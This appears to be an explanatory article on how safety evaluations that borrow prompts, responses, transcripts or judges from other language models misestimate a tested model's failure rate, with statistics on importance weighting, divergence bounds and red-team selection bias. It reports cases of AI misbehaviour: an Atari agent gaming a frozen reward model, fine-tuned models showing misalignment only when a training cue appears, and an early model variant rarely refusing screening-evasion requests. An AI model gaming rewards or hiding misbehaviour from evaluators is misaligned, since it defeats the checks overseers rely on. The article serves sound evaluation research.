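# Safety evaluations built from another model's outputs, and what they miss in the trained model

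## Where the material in a safety evaluation comes from

A safety evaluation of a language model estimates how often, or under what provocation, the model produces something its developer considers harmful, such as instructions for a weapon or encouragement of self-harm. In the simplest design, an evaluator writes some prompts, collects the model's responses and marks each one safe or unsafe. Many evaluations also use material from other models. The prompts may come from saved cases where an earlier model went wrong, other models may have written the responses being scored, and a test conversation may open with several turns from a previous release. Here, the *tested model* is the model whose safety is in question, and a *reference model* is any other model whose outputs or failures went into the test. The question is how well material from reference models can predict what the tested model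 will do once people use it.

### A model as a distribution over responses

Given a prompt *x*, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response *y*. The software that runs the model draws one response according to those probabilities, which is why the same question can get different answers. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) writes this distribution as π_θ(y | x), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model described this way, as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses, is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. The same description covers conversations if the whole exchange so far takes the place of the prompt, as in *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

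Safety is then measured by the *failure rate*, the share of responses, over a stated distribution of prompts, that count as unsafe. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in 200 draws, an evaluator who draws a single response will almost certainly record a pass. The failure rate depends on both the mix of prompts and the model's distribution over responses.

Fine-tuning deliberately changes the second ingredient. A freshly pretrained model continues text in the style of the internet pages it learned from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic method for turning it into an assistant. Developers first train it on example answers so that it learns to follow instructions (supervised fine-tuning). They then collect human preferences between responses and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences. Finally,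 they let the language model generate its own responses, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model's parameters by reinforcement learning. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this last step as making preferred answers more likely and disfavoured ones less likely. Fine-tuning therefore changes the model's distribution over responses, and the next round of training will change it again.

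The raw material for the reward model is the *preference pair*: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. The reward model r gives each response a single number, and training fits those numbers to the labels. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂:

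P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so the reward model learns from the labels how to rank the collected responses, and its scores for other kinds of response are extrapolations.

The output distributions of two related models can differ greatly. Lambert gives an example with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by fine-tuning that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

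Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often Tülu 3 wanders off the subject. Grading responses drawn from Tülu 3 is an *on-policy* test, because the responses come from the model being tested. Grading the Llama continuation is *off-policy*, and the very poor result would describe Llama rather than Tülu 3. Nobody would mistake Llama's result for Tülu 3's, because the two models' outputs look nothing alike. The mistake is easier to make with two successive releases of the same assistant, which sound much the same and may differ only in the rare responses that a safety test is meant to find.

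*Red-teaming* means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before somebody hostile does. Security teams did it first. With language models, the attacker is a person or another model that writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. A *judge* labels a response as a failure or not, and can be a person, a small classifier trained for the job, or another large language model with written instructions. Language models now do much of the judging because people are slow and expensive. Li and colleagues trace this practice to MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark of 80 two-turn dialogues, whose creators found that strong models such as GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time.

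### Four parts that can come from a reference model

A developer can take four parts of an evaluation from elsewhere: the prompts, the responses that get scored, the earlier turns of the conversation, and the data used to check the judge. Each kind of borrowing has a different effect on what the final number measures.

**Prompts.** Developers often keep a prompt because a reference model failed on it. OpenAI discloses this in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a benchmark of difficult user conversations, built around cases that existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that its error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Another test in the card uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts written by attacker models that were instructed to break past GPT models. Two of those earlier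 models, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, refuse less often on this set than GPT-6 Astra does. OpenAI says their lower scores are expected because of how the prompts were created.

The tested model writes its own responses here, so the test is on-policy in that respect. It measures how often the tested model fails on prompts where the reference model failed, or at least where somebody was trying to make the reference model fail. This is a fair way to check whether old vulnerabilities remain, but it is a poor measure of the overall failure rate, and it gives no information about prompts that the reference model handled well and the new model does not. It also favors the new model a little in comparisons, since the older models were the ones under attack when the set was made.

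Developers sometimes try to convert a result on hard prompts into an estimate for ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes a test for gender stereotypes with over 600 prompts, chosen because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, showed high rates of bias on them. OpenAI describes the prompts as ten times harder than ordinary traffic and divides the result by ten, which gives GPT-5.5 Instant a score of 0.0101. This is a reasonable rough correction, but how much harder the prompts are depends on the model being tested, so a factor that suited models from GPT-4o-mini's time may not suit GPT-5.5 Instant.

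Some safety evaluations give the tested model ready-made responses to score, so it may write nothing itself. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, two widely used collections of preference pairs, each consist of prompts, responses and labels. A reward model's accuracy on such a collection is the percentage of pairs in which it scores the response labeled better higher than the other. This percentage doesn't measure the behavior of the policy that developers may later train with that reward model.

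Razeghi's notation makes the point almost embarrassingly plain. He defines the off-policy risk as the average of a loss ℓ(x, y), a penalty for misaligned behaviour, over prompts and responses from the fixed collection. Neither the loss nor the collection depends on θ. Swap the tested model for any other model in the world and the average stays exactly where it was. (Razeghi goes on to bound the gap between this risk and the on-policy one by the distance between the two response distributions.)

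A tested model can also act as the scorer, with instructions to pick the better of two answers. The score then does depend on the tested model, but it measures whether the model can tell a good answer from a bad one, and a model may pick an answer that it would seldom give. Razeghi lists some behaviour that no fixed set of candidate answers can reveal, such as how often the model asks a clarifying question before answering, or which of two conflicting principles it follows in its own answers.

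The *prefix* is the part of a conversation that comes before the response under test. In what Li and colleagues call static dialogue evaluation, the prefix is a fixed transcript, and the tested model's reply does not affect what follows. In an interactive evaluation, the user's next message depends on the model's last reply, so each tested model has its own conversation.

Suppose a user voices a paranoid belief, and by its second reply an older model has started to play along. An evaluator gives this transcript to a new model and grades the third reply, which is on-policy even though the prefix is off-policy. The grade measures how the new model responds after another model's mistakes, which is useful because users do paste in old conversations and switch models partway through. But the new model might never have played along, in which case the test exaggerates the danger. The new model might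 also have problems that build up over several of its own replies and that no inherited transcript contains. For mental health and self-harm, OpenAI therefore tested GPT-5.5 Instant with simulated users whose messages respond to the model's, and counted every assistant message in the conversation, whereas its standard evaluations grade only the last one. Borrowing a prefix can still be a sensible choice. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, keeps the opening of real conversations with an older model and has the new model write the next response.

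**The judge's track record.** This is the least visible of the four. Even when the prompts are new and the tested model writes every response, the evaluation relies on a judge that has usually been checked against human labels on particular responses from particular models. In the stereotype test for GPT-5.5 Instant, the judge is GPT-4o, and OpenAI notes that its ratings agreed with human ratings. The answers in that comparison presumably came from models of GPT-4o's generation, and the agreement figure measures only how well GPT-4o rates those answers. If a newer model expresses a stereotype more subtly, or puts a harmful answer in more careful language, the judge can miss it while its reported accuracy doesn't change. The 80% figure from MT-Bench has the same limitation because it is based on answers that models gave in 2023.

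A single evaluation can use other models in more than one place. In the stereotype test, for example, the prompts come from one older model's failures, and another older model is the judge.

### Why developers borrow

The obvious reason to build an evaluation from another model's outputs is cost. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* describes data collection as a critical bottleneck, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* separates methods that use only preferences collected in advance, possibly on the outputs of a model at an earlier stage of training, from methods that gather new ones during training. Evaluators face the same choice. A human label on a pair of responses remains usable for that pair, so any number of reward models can be tested on it without paying for new labels, but labels on the tested model's own responses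 become outdated as soon as that model changes.

Failures are also rare, so random sampling is wasteful. If a model misbehaves on one ordinary prompt in 10,000, an evaluator who draws 1,000 ordinary prompts has only about a 10% chance of finding a failure. Prompts that made an earlier model fail are a much better source. OpenAI introduced its production benchmarks when models were scoring so close to the maximum on the older standard tests that further progress was hard to see.

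A fixed set of prompts also makes it easier to compare models. OpenAI compares GPT-5.5 Instant with its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, using McNemar's test, a statistical test for paired results that requires giving both models the same prompts. The test uses only the prompts on which one model passed and the other failed, and measures whether the split is too lopsided to be chance. Two of the eight categories of disallowed content showed statistically significant changes, both for the worse. The share of safe responses fell from 0.867 to 0.703 for gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 for sexual content. Conversations that adapt to each model lack this advantage, because the models receive different messages after the first one.

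The last reason is that safety testing has to start before the final model exists, so testers work on whatever is available. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from October 26, 2026, three weeks before its public release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the external safety classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout. The early result was correct for the variant tested and led to a repair, but within two weeks it was wrong as a description of the updated variant. The reference model in this case was an earlier variant of the tested model.

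### The worry in its first form

The concern that a scorer may meet behaviour nobody has checked it on is older than chat assistants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, proposed aligning AI agents by training a reward model on a user's feedback and then training the agent to earn its reward. Leike and colleagues saw that the plan depended on how good the reward model was in situations the feedback had not covered. Machine learning models give meaningful predictions mainly on inputs like those they trained on, and the problem that arises when the inputs change is known as *distribution shift*. They therefore wanted a reward model that would be accurate off-policy, "on states the agent has never visited", where a state is any situation the agent can get into.

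They meant to use that accuracy to guide the agent toward good outcomes it had not yet tried and away from bad ones. Avoiding bad outcomes mattered more for safety, because feedback on what an agent has already done comes too late when the outcome must never happen.

"Off-policy" seems to describe a strength here and a defect in the discussion of test sets, but the two uses are consistent. A reward model that was accurate everywhere could grade any policy, and it wouldn't matter whose responses evaluators used to check it. Off-policy test sets are a problem because real reward models make errors, and training pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake.

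Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows this happening in Atari video games, where the true score is available for comparison. The experimenters used a fully trained, frozen reward model to train a new agent from scratch. During training, the frozen model's reward kept rising while the actual game score collapsed. The new agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated, and without further human feedback nothing could correct the error. In these experiments, learned rewards tracked the true score well in games such as Beamrider and Q*bert but badly in Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

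As a remedy, they suggested collecting feedback while the agent trains, so that the reward model keeps up with the states the agent visits. They also proposed asking users about hypothetical situations in advance, and training agents to search for weaknesses in the reward model as a red team would. None of this was a full solution, and they admitted that they did not know what a principled one would look like. They discussed five approaches to establishing that the result was safe. One was to test on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data, which is ordinary practice in machine learning and which they noted applies readily to reward models. The Atari agent shows the limit of that practice, because the behaviour it learned could lie well outside any such distribution.

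## How large the error can be, and how to measure the shift

When an evaluator scores a reference model's answers instead of the tested model's, the error depends on how much the two sets of answers differ and whether the difference is in the harmful ones. The overall difference gives an upper bound on the error. Which answers differ usually matters more, but is much harder to measure.

### A ceiling on the gap

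Razeghi compares the off-policy risk with an on-policy risk, using the same prompt distribution ρ for both. On-policy responses come from the tested model's distribution π_θ(y | x), and off-policy responses come from a fixed distribution q(y | x), which may belong to one reference model or a mixture of several. The loss ℓ(x, y) lies between 0 and a maximum L.

On-policy risk: R_on = average of ℓ(x, y) with x from ρ and y from π_θ(· | x)

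Off-policy risk: R_off = average of ℓ(x, y) with x from ρ and y from q(· | x)

If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, R_on is the tested model's failure rate and R_off is the reference model's failure rate on the same prompts.

*Total variation* (TV) measures the distance between the two distributions. For one prompt x, it is half the sum of |π_θ(y | x) − q(y | x)| over all possible responses y, and for the whole test, it is the average of these values over prompts. TV is 0 when the two models behave identically and 1 when they never give the same response to the same prompt.

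To bound the gap, subtract one risk from the other. What remains is the sum of ℓ(x, y) times the change in each response's probability. Some responses became more likely and others less likely. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the total gained equals the total lost, and that amount is exactly TV. The gap is widest when every response that gained probability carries the full loss L and every response that lost probability carries none (or the other way round). So:

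|R_on − R_off| ≤ L × TV

Razeghi's version has an extra factor of 2 because his proof uses a standard result for functions that range from −1 to 1. A failure label ranges only from 0 to 1, so the factor is unnecessary and the gap in failure rates is at most TV.

Here is a made-up example, with all possible answers sorted into three kinds.

| Answer | Reference model | Tested model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
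| Safe | 0.900 | 0.80 | −0.100 |
| Borderline | 0.099 | 0.15 | +0.051 |
| Harmful | 0.001 | 0.05 | +0.049 |

If only harmful answers count as failures, the borrowed estimate is 0.1% and the true rate is 5%. TV is 0.10, so this error of 4.9 percentage points is well within the bound. The bound isn't much help, though, because an evaluator who knew the borrowed rate and the TV could conclude only that the true rate was between 0 and 10.1%. The bound limits the difference in percentage points, but for rare failures people care about the ratio, which is 50 here.

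Sampling makes this worse. With 1,000 answers from the reference model, the chance of seeing no harmful answer is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. An evaluator who saw none would compute the usual 95% upper limit of about 0.3%. That limit is correct for the reference model, but the tested model's rate is more than sixteen times that limit. Collecting a million reference answers would only give a more precise estimate of the reference model's 0.1% rate.

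The derivation also assumes that both sides use the same prompts. A preference dataset that varies only the responses to each prompt meets this condition if its prompts resemble real use. A collection of prompts on which an earlier model failed does not, and its error can exceed the bound.

### Reweighting the borrowed answers

Statistics has a textbook correction for samples from the wrong distribution, called *importance sampling* or *importance weighting*. The evaluator multiplies the loss on each borrowed response by the weight

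w(x, y) = π_θ(y | x) / q(y | x)

and then averages as before. A response that the tested model would give twice as often as the reference model counts double. The average of w × ℓ over reference responses equals the on-policy risk exactly, because the q in the denominator cancels the probability of having drawn the response. As *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) spells out, the only requirement for an estimate that is right on average is that the reference model can produce every response that contributes to the risk. How much the estimate jumps around is a separate matter.

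In the example, a harmful answer has weight 0.05 / 0.001 = 50, so each one among 1,000 reference answers adds 5 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is therefore 0% with probability 37%, 5% with probability 37%, 10% with probability 18%, and 15% or more the rest of the time. It averages the correct 5% over many runs, but a single run can be far off.

The size of the error depends on which model supplies the answers. If the two models are swapped, so that the reference is harmful 5% of the time and the tested model 0.1%, then 1,000 borrowed answers contain about 50 harmful ones, each with a weight of 0.02. The estimate is then near 0.1%, with a typical relative error of about 14%. *Estimating Great Expectations* gives the general rule that the ideal source draws each response in proportion to its contribution to the quantity being estimated. For a failure rate, the ideal source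 produces only the tested model's failures, in the same relative proportions as the tested model. A reference model that fails often can therefore be quite a good source for estimating the failure rate of a model that rarely fails, but the reverse works badly. In *Monte Carlo*, a lecture on simulation methods, Owen (2018) notes that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

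The usual check is the *effective sample size* (ESS), the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Equal weights give an ESS equal to the number of samples, and one dominant weight gives an ESS near 1. In the example, the ESS of a large sample is about 29% of the number of answers drawn.

This check looks best when the sample contains no harmful answers. If none of the 1,000 answers is harmful, the remaining weights are 0.89 for safe answers and 1.52 for borderline ones, and the ESS is about 96%. But the estimated harmful rate is then zero, while the true rate is 5%. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn against the same mistake, which is judging convergence by a variance estimated from the sample itself.

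They also work out how many samples are needed to estimate a rare event's probability with small relative error. The number depends on how far the reference distribution is from the tested model's distribution *restricted to the rare event*. In the three-answer example, their formula gives 1,000 samples, so the evaluator above was right at the threshold.

### Why the correction collapses on long text

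A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The weight is therefore also a product, with one ratio per token, so small discrepancies multiply. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models with slightly outdated samples, describes how this produces heavy-tailed weights, where a few samples dominate the estimate.

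How fast this happens depends on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. KL(π‖q) is the average of log(π/q) over responses drawn from π, measured in *nats* when the logarithm is natural. For text, the divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token.

Now suppose that log w is roughly normal across the reference answers, which is plausible if it adds up many small contributions. Call its variance s². The weights must average 1, and this forces the mean of log w to be −s²/2. Under the tested model's own answers the mean is +s²/2 instead, and that mean is the KL divergence by definition. The average squared weight is exp(s²), and for a large sample the effective share of the samples is 1 divided by that. So:

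ESS / N ≈ exp(−s²) = exp(−2 KL)

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) gives a closed formula for two normal distributions, which reduces to the same expression when their spreads are equal.

A 200-token answer is short, perhaps 150 words. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token is also small, about what results when the two models' probabilities for a typical token differ by 14%. Over 200 tokens, it adds up to 2 nats. The effective share is then exp(−4), or 1.8%, so 1,000 borrowed answers give an estimate about as precise as 18 answers from the trained model would. At 0.05 nats per token, the total is 10 nats and the share is about two in a billion.

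Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the sample size needed for an ordinary average is closer to exp(KL) than to the exp(2 KL) that the variance suggests, with some slack that depends on how much log w varies. For a KL of 10 nats, that is roughly 22,000 samples instead of 485 million. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that variance squares the weights, so rare, huge ones dominate, while KL averages their logarithms, which damps them. The gap between the two criteria can be arbitrarily large. However, the exp(KL) criterion only covers quantities that are not themselves tiny. For rare failures, the stricter condition on the rare event applies, and it gets harder to meet the more the tested model's harmful answers differ in wording from the reference model's.

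The TV bound is no more useful on long text. *Pinsker's inequality* states that TV is at most the square root of KL/2, so at 2 nats the bound is already 1, which holds for any two models. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in training, where it bounds the error from updating one policy with samples from a slightly different one. For a response of 4,096 tokens with a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at each token, the classical bound is 1,677, on a task whose reward cannot exceed 1. The paper's improved bounds are between 4 and 8 under favourable assumptions, which is still above 1.

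*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested importance weighting on real models. The experiment used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Answers from Llama 3.3 70B served as the borrowed data for estimating the quality of four other systems. These were the same model with the same instructions but a different random seed, the same model with modified instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version told to be unhelpful. Scores from GPT-5 served as the ground truth.

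For the three systems that differed, the raw ESS was between 0.4% and 0.7%. For the identical copy it was 26% instead of 100%, so the weights themselves were unreliable. Landesberg and Narayan attribute that shortfall to problems in computing the probabilities, such as small numerical differences between runs on a hosted service.

Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised the ESS above 80% for every system but didn't help them compare systems. Given two systems, the smoothed estimates picked the better one 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Smoothing evens out the weights on the answers in the sample, but it can't supply answers that the reference model didn't produce. To measure this lack of coverage, they marked out a region of unsurprising text that covers 90% of a system's own answers and calculated the share of borrowed answers that fell inside. The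 share was 19% for Llama 3.1 405B and 49% for the modified instructions. They can't cleanly separate the effects of poor coverage and the faulty probabilities, and both probably contributed.

Capping the weights is another common fix, but it introduces a bias. This bias matters a great deal here because the cap reduces the weight of answers that the tested model gives far more often than the reference model does. If the evaluator in the three-answer example capped every weight at 10, the expected estimate would fall from 5% to 1%.

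Importance weighting suits cases where nobody can run the policy in question, or where running it is expensive. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, wanted to predict human ratings of a dialogue system without paying people to talk to it. They could not compute the weights directly, so they learned them from logged conversations, and still noted a statistical limit on accuracy when the weights are large. Weighting is less useful for single answers from a language model because, as Landesberg and Narayan point out, generating text is cheap and grading it is expensive. They drew new answers from each system, scored them with a cheap judge calibrated against a sample of GPT-5 scores, and ordered pairs of systems correctly 94% of the time.

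An outside evaluator often can't compute the weight, because it requires the probability that the tested model assigns to text it didn't write. Landesberg and Narayan found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer this probability for their chat models.

### Which part of the shift counts

If an evaluator can't reweight, it is still risky to measure the shift and trust the borrowed result when the shift is small, as the derivation of the bound shows. The change in failure rate is the total probability gained by some failing responses minus the total lost by others. Probability that moves between safe responses doesn't affect it.

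A large shift can therefore be harmless. If fine-tuning made a model put every answer in bullet points, hardly any response would match an old one word for word and TV would be close to 1, but the failure rate might not change. Similarly, if the extra 4.9 points in the table above went to borderline answers instead of harmful ones, TV would still be 0.10 and the failure rate would stay at 0.1%.

A tiny shift can also be serious. If the failure rate rose from 0.1% in the reference model to 0.6% in the trained model, with the difference taken from safe answers, the total variation distance (TV) would be 0.005, but failures would be six times as common.

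*Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) makes a related distinction for *quantized* models, which store their parameters at lower precision to save memory. It counts the questions that only one of the two models, compressed or original, answers correctly, and separates those the compressed model gained from those it lost. If 50 answers become correct and 50 become incorrect, the score doesn't change. The same applies to safety if answers are scored as safe or unsafe instead. A measure of distance gives the total amount of change, but not how much of it was in each direction.

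A small average TV can hide large differences on a few prompts. TV for a test is the average of the TVs for its prompts, so two models could disagree completely on one prompt in 1,000, agree on the rest, and have a TV of 0.001. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) raises the same problem with fine-tuning methods that limit the average loss of safety relative to the original model. Safety can get much worse on a small set of prompts while the average stays within its limit, because many easy prompts offset them.

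Even harmless training data can cause a harmful shift. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 benign examples severely degraded a model's safety.

### KL from token probabilities

KL is the most common measure of shift, partly because reinforcement learning from human feedback already uses it to keep the new model close to the old one. It can't be computed exactly, because that would require a sum over every possible string. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes a simple way to estimate it by sampling responses from one model and averaging the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true KL never is. The paper's improved method computes the exact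 divergence between the two models' next-token predictions at each position in a sampled response, then adds these up. On GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning towards positive film reviews, this gave much steadier estimates with no extra computation.

KL depends on which model's answers it is averaged over. In the three-answer example, it is 0.16 nats when averaged over the tested model's answers and 0.06 nats when averaged over the reference model's. The harmful answers account for most of the difference. They contribute 0.20 nats to the first figure, which the safe answers partly offset, and almost nothing to the second, because the reference model rarely gives them. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) averages over the original model's text because it studies how compression disturbs that model's choices. A safety evaluator is looking for new behaviour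 and should therefore sample from the tested model.

Even when the divergence is measured in the right direction, averaging it over tokens can hide a large difference at the token that matters. Suppose the first token decides whether a 200-token answer refuses or complies with a dangerous request, and the two models agree on every token after it. The reference model complies 0.1% of the time and the tested model 5%. The divergence over the whole answer is about 0.15 nats, or 0.0007 per token. That is far below the 0.01 per token of the earlier calculation, even though the tested model complies fifty times as often as the reference model. Li, Liu and colleagues prove more generally that however small the expected divergence over a sequence, the divergence at a particular point in it can still be large, provided the models seldom reach that point.

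Fine-tuning can leave most of a model's next-token predictions almost unchanged. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba measured the shift in models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Their main base model was Qwen2.5-32B, with two versions fine-tuned by different methods, SimpleRL and DAPO. They took each fine-tuned model's answers to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and compared its next-token predictions with the base model's at every position. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that never exceeds log 2, was near zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

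The team then tested whether the few remaining positions mattered. They let the SimpleRL model write its answers but, at some of the positions where the models disagreed, used the base model's token instead. Replacing about 29 tokens per answer, or 5%, lowered accuracy from 25.5% to the base model's 8%. For DAPO, replacing about 173 tokens, or 10%, lowered it from 44.8% to the same level. Most of the substituted tokens looked reasonable to a reader. In the opposite experiment, putting about 38 SimpleRL tokens into each of the base model's answers raised its accuracy to the SimpleRL level.

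These results are about mathematics, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They do show that two models can agree at almost every position and still behave very differently. The shift was also largest, on average, near the start of an answer, which often determines whether the model refuses or helps. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions, so the low figures apply to this kind of reinforcement learning, not to fine-tuning in general.

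KL is more useful if the evaluator measures it on the right prompts. *DataShield* (2026) scores harmless-looking training examples by how much they are likely to erode a model's safety. A model fine-tuned on the low-risk examples had minimal KL divergence from the original model on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. This gives some support for using KL as a warning sign, but it doesn't show how many failures to expect at a given divergence.

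### Classifiers and embeddings

One way to measure the shift without token probabilities is to train a classifier to tell the two models' outputs apart. With equal numbers of outputs from each model, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, so the classifier's accuracy sets a lower limit on TV. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 96.8% accuracy in telling Qwen2.5-7B's base version from its instruction-tuned version. That implies a TV of at least 0.936 on the prompts used, so the upper bound on the error rules out almost nothing.

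Classifiers can tell models' outputs apart for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch on the same data, and a classifier still identified the source of a text 55.6% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. Even models of the same size that differed only in their random starting parameters produced distinguishable text. High accuracy may therefore only mean that one model uses certain phrases more often than another.

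A low accuracy isn't reassuring either. In the three-answer example, the best possible classifier that saw only the kind of answer would be right 55% of the time. Harm can increase fiftyfold even at this accuracy, which many evaluators would dismiss.

*Embedding distance* has similar weaknesses. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings land close together, and the evaluator compares the two sets of points, for instance by the distance between their centres. Unlike raw token probabilities, this measure ignores some trivial rewording. But topic and style account for much of where a text lands, so two versions of the instructions for a chemical procedure may land at almost the same point even if only one includes a crucial quantity. And if 5% of the answers move, the centre moves only a twentieth as far as those answers do on average.

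### Counting kinds of behaviour

The simplest option is to sort both models' responses into a few classes, such as refusal, clarifying question, safe help and harmful help, and compare the rates. Merging responses into classes can only reduce the measured TV, because differences within a class disappear. This is useful when those differences are only in phrasing. If one of the classes is exactly the failure in question, the difference in its rate is the gap the evaluator wants to measure. In the example, 1,000 answers from the tested model would contain about 50 harmful ones, giving an estimate of 5% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so the evaluator would no longer need the borrowed answers.

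Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turned this kind of comparison into a continuous check for models that change after their first evaluation. Their test examines outputs as they arrive and raises an alarm when there is strong enough evidence of a change, while controlling the rate of false alarms. The user sets a tolerance so that changes too small to matter don't trigger the alarm. In trials on toxicity and translation quality, the test detected changes with hundreds of prompts. Detecting failures that occur at a rate of one in 10,000 would take far more prompts, unless the evaluator sampled risky kinds of prompt more heavily.

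The classes can also be too coarse. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studies *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. Two models with the same overall rate of misalignment may be misaligned in different ways, so the paper's benchmark compares each fine-tuned model with its base model on eight separate behaviours. It also tracks capability, coherence and refusals, because a model that has only become incompetent or more willing to comply can look misaligned. Models fine-tuned on harmless data serve as controls, which helps separate the effect of the bad data from the shift that any fine-tuning causes.

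Even with good classes, an evaluation can miss a shift if it uses the wrong prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers fine-tuned on bad security advice written by another model, Qwen3-32B, with prompts that openly asked for poor recommendations. The fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 0% of the time. When the researchers added a cue that recalled the training setting, the rate was 11.6% overall and 29.8% on one question. Comparing rates on the standard questions alone would have found no shift.

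A list of classes contains only those that someone thought to include. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods that look for differences between two versions of a model without such a list. In the simpler method, a language model reads outputs from both versions and describes how they differ. The other picks out features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into more interpretable parts. The two methods performed comparably, and the language model tended to find more abstract differences. An evaluator could use either method to find a class worth counting, and would then have to count it in the tested model's own answers.

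## Red-team prompts collected by attacking another model

Counting failures in the tested model's own answers gives its failure rate in use only if the prompts resemble real use. Red-team prompts don't, because somebody attacked a reference model and kept only the prompts that worked. Even if every answer is judged correctly, the tested model's score on these prompts can be far from its failure rate in use.

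### What selecting on failure does to the score

Suppose users send 10,000 different prompts equally often, and a model either always fails on a given prompt or never does. The reference model and the tested model each fail on 500 prompts, with 100 in common.

| | Reference fails | Reference passes | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model fails | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Tested model passes | 400 | 9,100 | 9,500 |
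| All prompts | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The red-team set is the 500 prompts in the first column. The tested model fails on 100 of them, so its measured failure rate is 20%, four times its true rate of 5%.

No standard factor can correct this, because the score depends on how much the two models' failures overlap. If the failures were unrelated, about 25 of the 500 prompts would break both models by chance, and the score would be correct at 5%, but the set would be no better than 500 prompts picked at random. If the developer had already trained away everything that broke the reference model, the overlap and the score would both be zero. The true rate could be 5% in all of these cases.

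Comparisons between models are also misleading. The reference model fails on its own set 100% of the time by construction, so the tested model looks five times as safe when the two are equally safe. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with the older models its attackers had targeted has a milder form of this problem. Leaving the reference model out of the comparison doesn't fully solve the problem. A third model that failed on 800 of the 10,000 prompts, but shared only 50 of those failures with the reference model, would have a 10% failure rate on the set and look twice as safe as the tested model, despite failing more often overall.

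The third error, that the set misses 400 of the tested model's 500 failures, is probably the worst for safety. Suppose the developer trains the model until it passes, and the training fixes the 100 shared failures and changes nothing else. The score falls from 20% to 0%, but the true failure rate falls only from 5% to 4%. Real training would also change the model's behavior on other prompts, perhaps for the better, but the set would not measure this.

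### Questions written to fool a model

Researchers who study language understanding ran into these problems before safety testers did. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) argued in *Dynabench* that models were getting outstanding scores on benchmarks while still failing simple challenge examples. On their platform, which started with four language tasks, people try to write examples that a target model gets wrong but another person would get right.

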